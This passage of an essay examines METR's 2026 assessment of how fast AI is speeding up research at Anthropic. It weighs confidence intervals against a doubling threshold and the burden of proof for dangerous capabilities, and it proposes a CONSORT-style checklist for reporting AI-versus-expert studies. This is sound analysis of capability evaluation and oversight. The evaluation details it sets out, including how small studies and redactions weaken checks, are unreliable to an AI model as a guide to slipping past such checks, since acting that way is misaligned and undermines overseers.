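METR had much deeper access to Anthropic's data and staff in a separate assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026, which it published on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's main measurement, that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

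That interval includes 2, so a doubling is neither established nor ruled out. Anthropic's threshold counts only acceleration due to AI, which METR guesses is about 80% of the total, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Taking 80% of the increase gives a factor of about 1.7, with limits of 1.4 and 2.4. This interval also includes 2, even before allowing for uncertainty in the 80% figure.

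The estimate also depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses and was 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. The benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate progress in research as a whole.

METR also examined Anthropic's August risk report, which came before Opus 5.5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, contrasts the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research, "but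 not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put the central estimate just below 2 and admitted that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic thus publicly declared the threshold uncrossed, although its private wording left the question undecided.

On 5 November, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a further report within weeks on the company's pace and where it stands against its policy. In his statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he says that AI is speeding up research but "it's hard to say exactly how much".

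### Who carries the burden now

Anthropic assigns the burden of proof differently for different dangers. It says it is hard to be fully confident whether any model could significantly help someone make known chemical or biological weapons, so it treats its leading models as if they could. For AI research, it has declared that the threshold has not been crossed because it has not observed a sustained doubling. Different consequences of error could justify this, but the company would need to say what they are.

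The burden becomes harder to meet as models improve. The forum post *when the evaluator becomes the evaluated a critical analysis* describes how benchmarks could no longer rule out the capability in an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. In one experimental setup, the model achieved a 427-fold speedup on a task with a 100-fold threshold. According to the post, the verdict then rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Even if all 16 had agreed that the model could not replace a researcher, the one-sided 95% upper limit on dissent among similar staff would be 17%, and staff opinions are a poor substitute for measured performance. In October 2026, Anthropic staff estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence.

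OpenAI's public claims about automated research, by contrast, emphasise capability. The Indian Express quotes the company as "making strong progress" toward an AI researcher by March 2028. That claim can't be tested because it specifies no comparator, tasks or margin. Calling a system an "automated research intern" would suggest parity with a junior colleague, but readers would still need to know which interns it was compared with, how much supervision each had and how large a shortfall was acceptable. The burden of proof lies with the company, especially if it expects others to reorganise their work around the system.

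### Does a verdict discard too much?

One objection is that three verdicts are a crude summary of an interval. Opus 4.8, with a lower limit of 0.45, is undecided at a margin of 0.5 but would have matched at 0.44. Anthropic's August report shows that a threshold can mislead readers. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and, as Brinsa recounts, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

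This is a good reason to publish the interval beside the verdict, but not to drop the verdict, because a developer has to decide whether or not to install safeguards. Without a rule fixed beforehand, the developer can interpret a borderline interval however suits it. Readers who prefer a different margin can apply it to the published interval.

Another objection is that a precautionary default would treat nearly every model as dangerous, because most small studies end undecided. With eight tasks, Opus 4.8's spread and a margin of 0.5, any estimate between about 0.22 and 1.15 is undecided. This range is wide, but leading models would cross it in about seven months if they kept doubling their efficiency on these tasks every 3.0 months, as they have recently. Using sixteen tasks would narrow the range to between 0.30 and 0.85, which models would cross in under five months at the same rate.

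The objection is strongest for university groups, which may be unable to afford more experts. It is weaker for a developer of frontier models, which can pay for a larger study and controls access to the systems. The developer has a reason to collect better evidence if an "undecided" result keeps safeguards in place, but it benefits from keeping the study small if that result allows release without them.

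### What to do when the result is undecided

An "undecided" result describes the evidence, and what to do about it depends on who is deciding. The parties should agree before the study on what they will do if the result is undecided, preferably something they can reverse if it turns out to be wrong.

A laboratory that is thinking of replacing its researchers with AI can first run a trial in which the researchers stay in charge and the AI does some routine experiments. For Opus 4.8, a flat prior gives a probability of about 9% that the true ratio is below 0.5. If a mistaken trial would cost at most nine times as much as a missed saving, the break-even probability is at least 10%, so the trial is worthwhile. Running it would be a sensible purchasing decision, but wouldn't justify announcing that the model matches experts.

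A developer worried about a dangerous capability can treat it as present for the time being, without declaring that it is present. Anthropic did something similar when it concluded that Opus 5.5 was below its threshold for novel biological weapons but still restricted access to some of the model's biology capabilities. The precaution should come with a date for the next test, because otherwise nobody has to resolve the doubt. Journalists and other researchers can report that the result is undecided and give the interval.

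### What a report has to contain

Readers can't reach any of these verdicts from a conclusion alone. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. This is a reason to withhold training methods, but a developer can usually state its margin, test level and interval without revealing those methods.

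Medicine has a model for such reports. CONSORT, a checklist for reporting randomised trials, has an extension for non-inferiority and equivalence trials. It asks investigators to justify the margin, base the sample size on it, state whether the confidence interval is one-sided or two-sided, and preferably show the interval and margin in a figure. Adapted to comparisons of AI with experts, the list would be:

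- the exact claim, who will rely on it, and whether the study set out to show a match or a shortfall
- the experts' qualifications, number per task, pay, time and use of AI, with evidence that they performed as well as similar people usually do
- the AI model's version, software, budget and instructions, and the efforts made to get its best performance
- how researchers chose the tasks, and the kind of work the conclusion covers
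- the margin and its scale, the reason for its size, and a dated record showing that researchers fixed it before seeing results
- the planned number of tasks, runs and expert attempts, and the power they give at that margin
- the test level, the method, and what counts as one independent observation
- scores for a floor and a weaker model, to show that the study could tell good work from poor
- the number of crashes, refusals, cheating runs and dropouts on each side, and whether treating them differently changes the verdict
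- the result on each task, and the overall estimate with its interval shown against the margin
- the verdict, the action agreed beforehand for an undecided result, and whether any claim of superiority was part of the plan
- what evidence the report withholds, and which conclusions depend on it, as METR set out in a table for its Anthropic assessment
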